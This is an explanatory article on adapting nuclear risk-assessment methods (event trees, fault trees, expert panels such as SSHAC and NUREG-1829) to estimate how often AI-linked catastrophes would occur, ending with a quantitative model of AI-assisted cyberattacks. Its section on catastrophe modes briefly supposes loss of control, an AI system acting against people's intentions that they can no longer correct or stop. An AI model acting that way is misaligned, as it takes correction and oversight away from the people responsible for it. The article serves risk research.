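# Adapting nuclear expert elicitation to estimate how often AI catastrophes would occur

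## How can an event that has never happened have a frequency?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), also called probabilistic safety assessment, is a method for estimating how often a complex system will fail badly and how much harm the failure will do. Analysts list the sequences of events that could end in an accident, estimate how likely each step is, and add up the results. They have records of equipment failures for some steps. For the others they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for asking specialists to estimate probabilities and state how uncertain they are. Nuclear regulators have worked with such estimates since the 1970s. Since 2024, several research groups have tried the same approach on artificial intelligence (AI), to estimate how often AI could contribute to a very damaging cyberattack or a deliberate epidemic, or people could lose control of an AI system.

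The worst AI catastrophes have never happened, but engineers first estimated the frequency of meltdowns at American commercial reactors of the modern type before any had occurred.

### Risk, frequency and probability

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, break risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They define risk as the full list of answers, where each entry is a triplet of a scenario, its likelihood and its damage. They reject the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. Under that formula, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equals the certainty of one death, though few people would treat them alike.

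Kaplan and Garrick distinguish two meanings of "likelihood", which they call frequency and probability. A frequency is the outcome of a repeated trial, even an imaginary one, such as running a plant for millions of years and counting the accidents per year. A probability is someone's degree of belief given certain evidence. An accident that has never happened therefore has a frequency, in the sense that the imaginary count would come out at some number. Nobody knows that number, so the analyst spreads probability over its possible values, and might be 90% confident that the frequency is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

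Risk analysts distinguish between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in the world, so even someone who knew the exact frequency of an accident would not know whether one will happen this year. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which evidence could reduce. Analysts express it as a spread over possible frequencies.

To get from a frequency to the chance of at least one event in a given period, analysts use

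P = 1 − exp(−frequency × time).

The formula applies when events occur independently and at a steady rate. If a period is divided into many short slices, the chance of no event in the whole period is the product of the chances of no event in each slice. As the slices get shorter, that product approaches exp(−frequency × time). At 0.0001 accidents per reactor-year, one reactor has about a 0.4% chance of an accident in 40 years. A fleet of 400 such reactors has about 0.04 accidents a year, or one every 25 years, and about an 80% chance of at least one in 40 years.

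The same formula shows how much an analyst can learn from a record with no accidents. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), counted some 200 reactor-years of operation without any fuel melting in commercial reactors of the types then in use. If the true frequency had been one in ten per reactor-year, the chance of such a record would have been about two in a billion. The chance would have been 14% at one in 100, 82% at one in 1,000, and 98% at one in 10,000. Under Bayes' theorem, which Kaplan and Garrick recommend for this purpose, the analyst multiplies the prior belief in each frequency by the corresponding chance and rescales the results to sum to one. This nearly eliminates belief in one in ten but hardly changes belief in one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, so the analyst needs some other source of knowledge to choose between those two.

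Kaplan and Garrick apply the same method to scenarios that nobody has thought of. They group these scenarios into a category called "other", which by definition has never occurred, and update on the years that have passed without it. This forces the analyst to estimate how often unlisted scenarios would occur. The estimate still depends heavily on the prior belief, for the reason just given.

### From a pipe break to a meltdown

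Engineers estimate how often a nuclear meltdown would occur by splitting the accident into steps. Meltdowns are too rare to count, but pumps fail to start and power supplies fail often enough for engineers to collect statistics.

A small example with invented numbers shows the procedure. The accident starts with an initiating event, here a pipe break that lets cooling water escape from the reactor. Emergency pumps should replace the water. If they do not, the fuel overheats and melts, and the containment building must contain the radioactivity. An event tree starts at the pipe break and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works or fails. A fault tree starts from a single failure, such as "no emergency cooling", and works backward to the combinations of smaller faults that would cause it. It links these faults with AND and OR.

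Suppose emergency cooling fails if the power supply fails OR if pump A AND pump B both fail. The power supply fails once in 1,000 demands. Each pump fails once in 100, so both fail once in 10,000 if their failures are independent. The fault tree then gives a probability of about 0.0011 for "no emergency cooling", which the analyst enters into the event tree. Suppose also that the pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and that the containment fails early in one meltdown out of ten.

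| Sequence after the pipe break | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | 0.001 × 0.9989 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.9 | about 1 in 1 million |
| Cooling fails, containment fails early | 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.1 | about 1 in 9 million |

In a full PRA, analysts repeat this for every initiating event they can think of, then add up the frequencies of the sequences that end in the same kind of damage.

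The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. *WASH-1400*, a history for the NRC (Bartel 2016), gives the example of two pumps that fail together because workers maintained both incorrectly. Engineers call these common-cause failures. If one pump failure in ten has a shared cause, the chance of losing both pumps rises about elevenfold, and the meltdown frequency in the example nearly doubles.

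### The Reactor Safety Study

American regulators did not use such calculations at first. They required designers to name the worst "credible" accidents and show that the plant could cope with them. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in its report WASH-740 that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts on how likely such an accident was and arrived at about one in a million per reactor-year. Bartel reports that some of those experts refused to give a number because doing so would lend credence to the idea that anyone could estimate the probability.

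A 1965 update estimated even greater harm because reactors had grown. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts to put that harm in context with probabilities. One contractor had so little operating data that it could only set an upper limit of one major accident per 500 reactor-years, or two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which combined judgment with failure data, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. The AEC did not publish the update.

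In 1966 the AEC's advisers recognized that a molten core in the new, larger reactors might breach the containment building. Until then the agency could argue that even the worst accident would release nothing. After that it had to argue that a release was possible but very improbable, and someone was bound to ask how improbable. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, a critic of nuclear power, asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused and promised a new study instead.

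Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, led the *Reactor Safety Study* from 1972. It is usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who recruited Rasmussen, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Some 60 people spent three years and about $4 million analyzing two reactors, and they combined event trees and fault trees into one method.

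The findings surprised the commissioners, who had approved the work believing that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. The 1974 draft put the frequency at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year, nearly sixty times higher. The team also found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk than the rupture of a large pipe, on which designers had concentrated. But most meltdowns would do far less harm than WASH-740 had suggested. Asking experts only for the overall risk would have revealed none of this, and it remains the best argument for breaking an accident into its component failures before estimating how often it would occur.

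The problem was the presentation. The executive summary listed a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident, one in 5 billion, beside the one in 4,000 chance for motor vehicles. The motor vehicle figure comes from counting deaths, while the reactor figure comes from a chain of estimates. The stated uncertainty in the estimated probabilities was only a factor of five either way.

After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the reviewers called the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow. They blamed sparse data, poor statistics and the handling of common-cause failures.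 One of the seven, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a frequency well below the limit that experience had already set. Analysts at Science Applications, Inc., who defended the study, agreed that its error bands were too narrow. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, they argued that the bands were too small by a factor of 13 and that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high.

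The NRC accepted the review in January 1979, but it did not reject the whole study, as people often say it did. In a policy statement, the commissioners withdrew their endorsement of the executive summary and said they did not consider the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable. They also supported extending the use of PRA in regulation wherever the data were adequate. The statement is preserved in a mailing by Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer with the same surname as the reviewer. The staff mainly heard the criticism, and one official quoted in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recalled a "chilling effect".

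Two months later, on March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Cooling water drained away, operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to this kind of accident, in which human error makes a small leak worse. Bartel makes clear that they had not foreseen the actual sequence. They had also studied a different make of reactor.

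The accident restored the method's reputation but did little to support its estimate of how often meltdowns would occur. About 50 American plants were running in 1975, so by March 1979 the country had accumulated very roughly 400 reactor-years of operation. At the estimated rate of one meltdown in 17,000 reactor-years, the chance of one by then was about 2%. Either the industry had been unlucky or the estimate was too low, and a single accident cannot settle which. A 1990 NRC study, with 15 more years of data, found the plants safer than WASH-1400 had. By then the NRC had also set numerical safety goals and begun to apply formal rules to its expert panels.

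### Two tools that came later

When one cause acts on several steps at once, a Bayesian network works better than an event tree or fault tree. It is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and a probability distribution for each variable given those that feed into it. In the pump example, "quality of maintenance" would have an arrow to each pump. An analyst who learned that pump A had failed would raise the probability of poor maintenance, and therefore the probability that pump B will fail too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) considers this useful for cyberattacks, in which late stages depend on the success of early ones. It also lists drawbacks. Arrows cannot run in a circle, so a standard network has no direct way to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. The probability tables also grow exponentially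 with the number of inputs. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no inputs needs 1,024 probabilities, most of which experts would have to supply.

Monte Carlo simulation handles uncertain inputs. A computer draws a random value from each input's distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results form a distribution for the final answer. Suppose a frequency is the product of three inputs, each uncertain by a factor of five either way. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 16 (for bell-shaped uncertainty on a logarithmic scale). If all three errors run in the same direction, the factor is 125. Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models assume independence, and they think this assumption is rarely justified.

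### Why AI researchers want frequencies

A catastrophe mode is a distinct way AI could lead to very large harm. One example is an epidemic that terrorists start with AI assistance. Another is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. For each mode, researchers want to estimate the expected number of events per year and the distribution of the harm.

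The developers of the most capable systems mostly use capability thresholds instead. Under their published safety frameworks, a company must add safeguards once a model can, for example, give "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. The harm from a model also depends on how many people would try to misuse it, what else they need, and how well their targets defend themselves. A company can therefore use a threshold to decide when to act, but not to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient or whether cyberattacks deserve more of its effort than epidemics. Some laws already measure harm in deaths or dollars, which no benchmark does. California's SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarize it, defines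 a catastrophic risk by reference to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damages.

Touzet and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty about AI to lack of knowledge. There is little historical data, outsiders have little access to the systems, and developers cannot fully explain how a trained model works. Reactor engineers were in a similar position in 1972, which makes their methods tempting.

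In other respects, reactors were easier to assess than AI. An attacker, unlike a failing pipe, looks for the weakest step and changes plans when defenders strengthen it. Rasmussen's team could spend three years studying two plants that would run for decades, but AI developers release new models within months. This makes it harder to convert a frequency into a probability, because the conversion assumes a steady rate. Finally, a reactor of that generation held about 100 tons of uranium, which limited the radioactivity that any accident could release. The harm from an epidemic or a loss of control over AI has no comparable limit short of the number of people alive.

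## How do nuclear expert panels turn disagreement into a distribution?

Earthquakes strong enough to damage a reactor are too rare in the eastern United States for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting them, so they use probabilistic seismic hazard analysis. This method combines a model of where and how often earthquakes occur with a model of how the shaking fades on its way to the plant. It gives how often per year shaking at the site will exceed each level of strength. Specialists disagree about both models.

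In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, each used experts to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. The average estimates from the two studies differed significantly, as did the judgments of individual experts within each study. These differences mattered because designers use such estimates to decide how much shaking a plant must withstand.

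The NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which spent four years studying how to use experts. The committee concluded that differences between hazard studies commonly came from procedure rather than technical disagreement. Two groups with similar knowledge of earthquakes could publish different hazard estimates because they questioned their experts and combined the answers differently. The committee's report, *Recommendations for probabilistic seismic hazard analysis* (1997), is therefore mostly about procedure. Reviewers at the National Academies credited it with substantial contributions, but noted that it covered eliciting and combining opinions much more fully than calculating the hazard.

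The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually known as NUREG-1150, assessed five American plants and was the first large study to question experts under detailed rules. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, the analysts reserved expert panels for the issues they expected to contribute most to the risk. The panels' answers allowed a full analysis of uncertainty, which the *Reactor Safety Study* had lacked. Hora and Iman (1989) set out the principles in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*: analysts should choose experts who differ from one another, train them against known biases in judgment, and document the findings completely.

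### The SSHAC process

The NRC has revised the committee's procedure twice. In 2012 it added practical advice drawn from 15 years of use, and in 2018 it published the current version, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*.

Each participant has a defined role. A resource expert presents data and explains their limits, without recommending a model. A proponent expert argues for a particular model and answers challenges to it. Evaluators judge the data and models impartially, and integrators combine the models they find defensible into a single weighted set. The same people normally act as both evaluators and integrators. If one of them wants to argue for their own theory, they must announce that they are switching to the proponent role, and return to impartiality afterward. Some scientists who did this later recommended against using their own models.

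The guidelines define four levels of study. At Level 1, about two people review the literature and build the models, and about two others review their work. At Level 2, the team also contacts outside experts individually and revises its models after seeing what hazard they imply. Level 3 studies have larger teams, usually five or more people, and three workshops. In the first workshop, the team and the resource experts discuss which issues affect the hazard most and what data exist. In the second, proponents of rival models debate them. The team then builds preliminary models, and in the third workshop it defends them before the reviewers. At Level 4, five to ten experts on each subject, or four to six small teams, build separate models, and a facilitator combines them, often with equal weights.

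Cost and duration rise most steeply between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 3 study with two teams of five, four reviewers, a manager and an analyst involves 16 people, not counting outside experts, and the manager must work at least half-time. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally good for regulatory purposes. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC asked American plants to reassess their earthquake hazard, and by 2018 all of them had a Level 3 study.

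Reviewers follow the project from its plan to its final report, so they can point out missing data while the team still has time to use them. The guidelines call this participatory peer review. The study is complete only when the reviewers confirm in a closure letter that the team considered the relevant evidence and justified its choices. They can confirm this without agreeing with the models.

### From rival models to a distribution

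The aim at every level is to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range covers its upper and lower limits.

Integrators usually turn disagreement into a distribution with a logic tree, a diagram that branches wherever experts disagree. Each branch has a weight, and the weights at each fork add up to one. Suppose the team gives a weight of 0.7 to a model in which earthquakes occur only on known faults and 0.3 to one in which they can occur anywhere in the region. It also gives 0.6 to a model in which shaking fades quickly with distance and 0.4 to one in which it fades slowly. This makes four combinations, and an analyst calculates the hazard for each.

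| Where earthquakes occur | How shaking fades | Weight | Frequency of damaging shaking per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known faults | Quickly | 0.42 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Known faults | Slowly | 0.28 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Anywhere | Quickly | 0.18 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Anywhere | Slowly | 0.12 | 20 in 100,000 |

The four frequencies and their weights form the distribution. Its median is 3 in 100,000 per year and its mean is about 4.6 in 100,000. More than half of the mean comes from the combination in the last row, although the team gave it only 12% of the weight.

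A small weight on a pessimistic model can therefore matter a great deal. The NRC tells integrators to leave out any model they cannot defend, rather than include it at a low weight to look inclusive. But it also warns that people tend to underestimate how much they do not know, and that the published models may not cover everything that could be true.

According to the NRC, there is no quantitative test of whether a team has captured the center, body and range, and if one existed, the panel would be unnecessary. Confidence in the result therefore has to come from the procedure and the reviewers' letter. This is a serious limitation, because reviewers can certify that a team considered every serious model but not that the true frequency lies within the team's distribution.

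### A panel on broken pipes

Engineers call a pipe break that lets cooling water escape, as in the earlier example, a loss-of-coolant accident. When Rasmussen's team worked on the *Reactor Safety Study*, reactors had too little operating history to estimate how often such pipes broke by counting breaks. According to the NRC's later account, the team relied mainly on records from oil and gas pipelines and adjusted for the length of pipe.

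Thirty years later, the regulator needed better estimates of how often pipes would break. Its rules required every plant to cope with a sudden, complete break of its largest pipe. Specialists thought such a break extremely unlikely, and the staff were considering a smaller one as the basis for design. They could not estimate the frequency of larger breaks by counting past ones, because only the smallest kind had ever occurred. Engineers could calculate how cracks grow, but small changes in their assumptions could change the results greatly. The staff therefore asked experts for estimates. NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008), known as NUREG-1829, documents the process.

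The staff approached 25 of 55 candidates and chose 12. The panel included European regulators, people from reactor vendors and plant operators, NRC consultants and industry researchers, all with at least 25 years of relevant experience. The panelists first met for three days in February 2003. They defined six break sizes by how fast water would escape, then listed the pipes and other components that could break, along with the materials, loads, aging processes and maintenance that would affect each one.

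At the same meeting, the staff explained common biases and tested the participants on questions with known answers, such as how many American men were 65 or older. For each question, participants gave a middle value, plus lower and upper bounds that were supposed to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The bounds contained it in only 206 of 299 cases, or 69%, so the ranges were too narrow, which is the usual finding.

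In a set of questions about chronic illness, participants' ranges contained the answer about 72% of the time for ratios and 61% for absolute numbers. The NRC also took this as support for its plan to ask about ratios. The support is weak, because participants did best, at 82%, on the question about the number of older men, which was not a ratio.

In the main elicitation, panelists compared each possible break with a base case, a precisely described situation whose frequency a few of them had estimated from past failures or crack calculations. A base case might be a particular pipe of a given material under given loads. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the base case has a frequency of one break in 100,000 years. A panelist judges another pipe three times as likely to break, and is 90% sure that the true ratio is between 0.5 and 20. The panelist's estimate for that pipe is then 3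 breaks in 100,000 years, with a range of 0.5 to 20.

Base cases spare panelists from having to guess tiny numbers, but they can also cause anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. The panelists had learned about anchoring in their training, and the staff deliberately gave them starting numbers anyway. An error in a popular base case could push many answers in the same direction. To limit this, the staff asked panelists to assess the accuracy of the base cases and to choose which method of estimating them to rely on. Many chose the estimates based on past failures.

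Panelists prepared their answers at their own workplaces, then each met separately with a team of interviewers for a day. They had to explain every answer but could skip questions outside their expertise. Afterward they revised their answers, met to discuss the preliminary results and the reasons behind them, and could revise again. Two outside statisticians reviewed the analysis, and the NRC asked for public comments. The report came out in April 2008, more than five years after the first meeting.

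### The estimates

For each panelist, the analysts added up the contributions of all the pipes and components. They assumed that if one contribution was near the top of its range, all the others were too. Under this assumption errors do not cancel, so the upper estimates come out high.

They also corrected for overconfidence, but only for panelists who had given unusually narrow ranges. They considered widening every range, but found that this could produce large increases they could not justify. For example, if ranges meant to contain the truth 90% of the time do so only 69% of the time, a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale needs to be about 1.6 times as wide. An upper bound ten times the middle value would become about 40 times the middle value, and the mean would rise about fivefold. However, the panelists may have been better judges of pipes than of chronic illness, so the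 69% is a poor guide to how much correction they needed.

The table gives the frequency of a break per plant per year for pressurized water reactors, the most common type in the United States. The low and high columns give the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Break wider than | Low | Median | Mean | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ inch | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 43 |
| 1⅝ inches | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 420 |
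| 3 inches | 1 in 4.8 million | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 7 inches | 1 in 71 million | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 630,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 14 inches | 1 in 2.4 billion | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 31 inches | 1 in 29 billion | 1 in 830 million | 1 in 34 million | 1 in 12 million |

The high estimate is about 33 times the low one for the smallest breaks and about 2,300 times for the largest. The range widens because the panelists had less evidence about larger breaks.

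We can compare the panel's estimates with operating experience only for the smallest breaks. For boiling water reactors, the panel's mean was 6.5 in 10,000 per year, and the recorded frequency through 2006 was 5.5 in 10,000. For pressurized water reactors, the panel's mean was twice the recorded frequency. Most of the recorded breaks in those reactors were ruptures of thin steam generator tubes, for which the panel's estimate nearly matched the record. For their other small breaks, the estimate was about five times the record, because panelists expected a known form of cracking to cause more failures. These comparisons aren't an independent test, because the panelists knew most of the record when they answered.

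By then, the American fleet of about 100 reactors, with an average age of 25 years, had run for very roughly 2,500 reactor-years. No larger break had occurred, but the record is too short to show whether the frequency is closer to one in 63,000 or one in 5 million. Frank von Hippel's doubt about frequencies well below the limit set by experience therefore applies to the lower rows of the table.

The estimates also leave out many causes of accidents. The staff told the panel to consider an average plant that followed the rules and operated much as plants had in the past. The staff excluded earthquakes, falling cranes, counterfeit parts, deliberate violations, and valves that stick open, such as the one that let cooling water drain away at Three Mile Island. Analysts have to estimate the accident frequencies from those causes separately and add them to the panel's estimates.

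### Twelve answers into one

The panelists mostly agreed about what could break pipes and why. Their numerical estimates differed much more, and for some break sizes the 95% confidence interval around the group's estimate spanned a factor of 1,000. The NRC tried several ways of combining the answers and found that the choice of method affected the results more than any other step in the analysis.

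The choice of average can greatly change the result. Suppose three panelists put the frequency of a break at one in a million, one in 100 million and one in 10 billion per year. The arithmetic mean, their sum divided by three, is about one in 3 million. The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is one in 100 million, or about 34 times lower. The highest estimate almost completely determines the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean weights each estimate equally on a logarithmic scale, so if one member of a 12-person panel raises their estimate a hundredfold, the group's estimate rises by less than 50%.

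The published table combines the panelists' answers using geometric means. In this study they came close to the median answers, and the NRC regarded them as a form of consensus. The analysts also tried arithmetic means and a mixture of the panelists' distributions. The mixture is equivalent to picking a panelist at random and then drawing a value from that panelist's distribution. Both methods could give significantly higher means and upper limits than the geometric means did.

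An advantage of the geometric mean is that no single extreme answer can dominate it. But someone who thinks the three panelists in the example are equally likely to be right should expect one break in about 3 million years (the arithmetic mean), not one in 100 million (the geometric mean). The arithmetic mean is therefore easier to defend for decisions about expected harm, if the people who gave the extreme answers deserve equal weight. The statistician Roger Cooke developed another approach, which gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analysts already know.

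The NRC declined to recommend one set of frequencies for every use, and its staff looked at the full range of results when they chose a break size for their proposed rule. Anyone who quotes a single number from an expert panel should therefore say how the analysts combined the experts' answers.

### The practices behind the panels

Before the main study, the NRC piloted its approach with its own staff. Participants filled in the questionnaire without an interviewer, and they misunderstood questions and gave poorer answers. They started from published frequencies that combined many conditions, and many participants found it too hard to project 35 years ahead in one step. The NRC changed all of this for the main panel, but a single pilot cannot show how much each change helped.

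The main practices in the pipe-break and seismic studies are these:

- Analysts divide the question into parts that specialists know something about, and calculate the total themselves.
- Organizers choose people with different training and employers, and disclose possible conflicts of interest.
- Everyone works from the same collection of data. Sponsors of seismic studies often pay for new measurements as well.
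- Participants practice giving probabilities and learn about common biases. The NRC calls awareness the most effective remedy for bias, but the pipe panel's training results give little reason to think that it is enough.
- Experts give written reasons with their numbers, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the analysis.
- Experts see what their answers imply and can change them. In early rounds of a seismic study, the NRC advises analysts to show only relative hazards, so that nobody steers toward a familiar or convenient total.
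- Independent reviewers check the work, in seismic studies from the beginning.
- Analysts test how far the result depends on their own choices, such as the method of combining answers.

The two kinds of panel differ on how much experts should influence one another. The pipe-break staff interviewed panelists separately because they feared that people would suppress doubts to fit in with the group. Under the NRC's seismic guidelines, experts are expected to learn from public argument rather than arrive with their answers ready. Separate interviews keep errors more independent, while discussion can correct mistakes and fill gaps in knowledge. The pipe-break panel used both methods, with members discussing the technical issues first, answering in separate interviews, and then having a chance to revise their answers after another discussion.

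The seismic guidelines also treat every study as a record of what was known at the time. When new evidence appears, a small Level 1 team checks whether it would significantly change the estimated hazard. The study's owner may then keep the study, revise part of it or replace it entirely. Replacing the whole study for a nuclear plant requires another Level 3 or Level 4 study.

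## How is an AI catastrophe broken into quantities that experts can estimate?

Analysts have to decide what the parts of an AI-assisted attack are before they can ask experts about them, because they have no ready-made list like the list of pipes an engineer uses to estimate how often a plant's pipes break. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published a method for doing this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The method has six steps: choose scenarios, split each one into quantities, estimate the risk without AI, pick measurements of what AI systems can do, ask experts how those measurements change the quantities, and combine the answers by simulation. Murray and colleagues developed it on cyberattacks and believe it also suits chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, manipulation and loss of control,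 but they make no such claim for gradual harms such as the loss of jobs.

### From 560 combinations to four quantities

A scenario combines an actor, a target and a means of attack. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues take these from existing lists. RAND, an American research institute, sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. American and British agencies list the sectors that count as critical infrastructure. Combining the attacker classes and sectors with a list of attack types gives 560 scenarios. The analysts drop implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded military target, and favor attacks that have been common. They also look for scenarios in which AI would make attackers more capable, let them attack more often, or enable attacks that were impossible before.

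They acknowledge that this selection favors familiar attacks, and think this may be justified when the estimate covers only the next 12 months. But the estimate counts the risk from omitted scenarios as zero, so it is a lower limit on the total risk. Jackson and colleagues note that a lower limit can help people compare risks or defenses but is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

For each scenario, the analysts estimate four quantities and multiply them:

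Expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

They separate actors from attempts because AI could both tempt more people to attack and let each attacker work faster.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 criminal groups each attack four small companies a year, which makes 200 attacks. To succeed, a group has to get into the company's network (probability 0.5), gain an administrator's rights (0.4), copy and encrypt the files (0.6) and extract a ransom (0.5). These probabilities multiply to 0.06, so 12 attacks succeed. If each one causes $200,000 of harm, the total is $2.4 million a year.

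If AI raises each of the four probabilities by a fifth, the number of successes roughly doubles, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07, and the total harm rises to about $5 million. If the number of groups, the attacks per group and the harm per success also each rise by a fifth, the total harm reaches $8.6 million. A company that tested its AI system for help with only one of these tasks would see a 20% improvement.

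Halving any factor in a product like this halves the harm, but AI has more room to improve some steps than others. A step that succeeds 40% of the time could become two and a half times as likely to succeed, while one that already succeeds 85% of the time could improve by less than a fifth. To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues do not ask how AI affects steps that succeed more than 85% of the time without it. This omission matters little for a single step, but in a scenario with four steps at 86%, it would overlook a possible increase of about 80% in the chance that all four succeed.

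Analysts must judge how finely to divide an attack. Murray and colleagues keep dividing until an expert can estimate each piece, and stop where good data exist for a step as a whole. They leave out any step an attacker could skip, and any that would fail for the same reason as an earlier one. The probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, so each extra step lowers the estimated chance that the attack succeeds. Ten steps that each succeed nine times out of ten give only a 35% chance of success, so an analyst who includes optional steps will make attacks look harder than they are.

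### The probability of success

Each probability refers to attackers who have already completed the earlier steps, and who have an AI system of a stated ability. Let B be the system's score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, and let S1 to Sk be the steps. Then

P(success | B) = P(S1 | B) × P(S2 | S1, B) × … × P(Sk | Sk−1, B),

where the vertical bar means "given".

Murray and colleagues arrange the steps in a Bayesian network and connect them with AND and OR, as in a fault tree. The formula above is a series of ANDs. They use OR when an attacker can try several routes to the same goal. Suppose that deceiving an employee gets a group into the network 37.5% of the time, and exploiting a software flaw does so 20% of the time. The chance that both fail is 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, so the chance that at least one works is also 0.5, the figure used in the example. They add a CHOICE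 connection for routes that exclude each other. For example, an attacker might smuggle data out through a hidden network channel or on an insider's USB stick, but would not risk exposure by trying both.

Networks of this kind normally include a "leak", the probability that the attacker succeeds by a route nobody listed. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, which makes the estimate too low. A leak of 10%, for example, would raise the attacker's chance of getting into the computer network from 50% to 55%. The leak covers unlisted routes within a scenario, much as Kaplan and Garrick's category "other" covers unlisted scenarios.

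### What AI adds

The analysts first estimate a baseline for every quantity, assuming attackers who make little or no use of AI. They rely on incident reports and historical rates, and at least one specialist reviews each scenario. Loss of control has no such baseline because it cannot happen without AI.

Murray and colleagues tested the review by altering three of the 12 probabilities in a ransomware scenario and rewriting the reasons to match. They warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer questioned all three, and they conclude that the process works, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because two of the objections were mild. The team had raised the chance of running malicious code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer called the estimates "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. They had also raised the chance of gaining an administrator's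 rights from 70% to 90%, which the reviewer again thought a little high. The reviewer plainly disagreed only with the third change, which cut the chance of collecting the victim's data from 90% to 25%. If an expert who has been warned about false values finds an estimate that was raised by 35 points only a little high, reviewers will probably miss smaller errors.

To estimate what AI adds, the analysts need key risk indicators, which are measurements that experts can use to infer the value of a step. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks. Controlled trials of people working with and without AI would be more informative, but they are expensive and apply to one AI model that developers will soon replace. Reports of real incidents are still too scarce. The analysts require that the best models still score well below the benchmark's maximum, that researchers accept the benchmark as meaningful,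 and that its tasks resemble the step in question. They must also be able to rank the tasks by difficulty, and they assume that a model that can solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones.

The analysts then pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they ask experts how likely the step would be to succeed if this were the hardest task the attacker's AI system could solve more than nine times out of ten. The answers form a curve relating benchmark score to probability. If experts put the chance of gaining an administrator's rights at 0.44 for one task and 0.52 for a harder one, the analysts would assign about 0.48 to a system halfway between the two. When developers release a new model, the analysts can read its effect off the curve without asking the experts again.

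The questioning follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a version of the Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing those of others. Each expert first studies the scenario alone and writes down estimates with reasons. The group then discusses the largest disagreements, while experienced forecasters probe the arguments. Everyone answers again, though they don't have to agree, and the analysts combine the second set of answers. For each estimate, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the limits. Asking for the limits before the best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

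For a scenario with 15 quantities and five levels of AI ability, each expert must make 75 estimates of four numbers each, or 300 numbers per round. Murray and colleagues report that one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field of attack, and such people are rare.

### From answers to a distribution

The analysts fit a curve to each expert's answers. For probabilities, they use the beta distribution, with parameters α and β. It covers only values between 0 and 1, and its height at a probability p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Its mean is α/(α + β), and if both parameters exceed 1, it peaks at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2). For example, if an expert's best guess for a step is 0.4, with a 90% range from 0.15 to 0.73, a beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 4 fits these answers and has a mean of 0.43.

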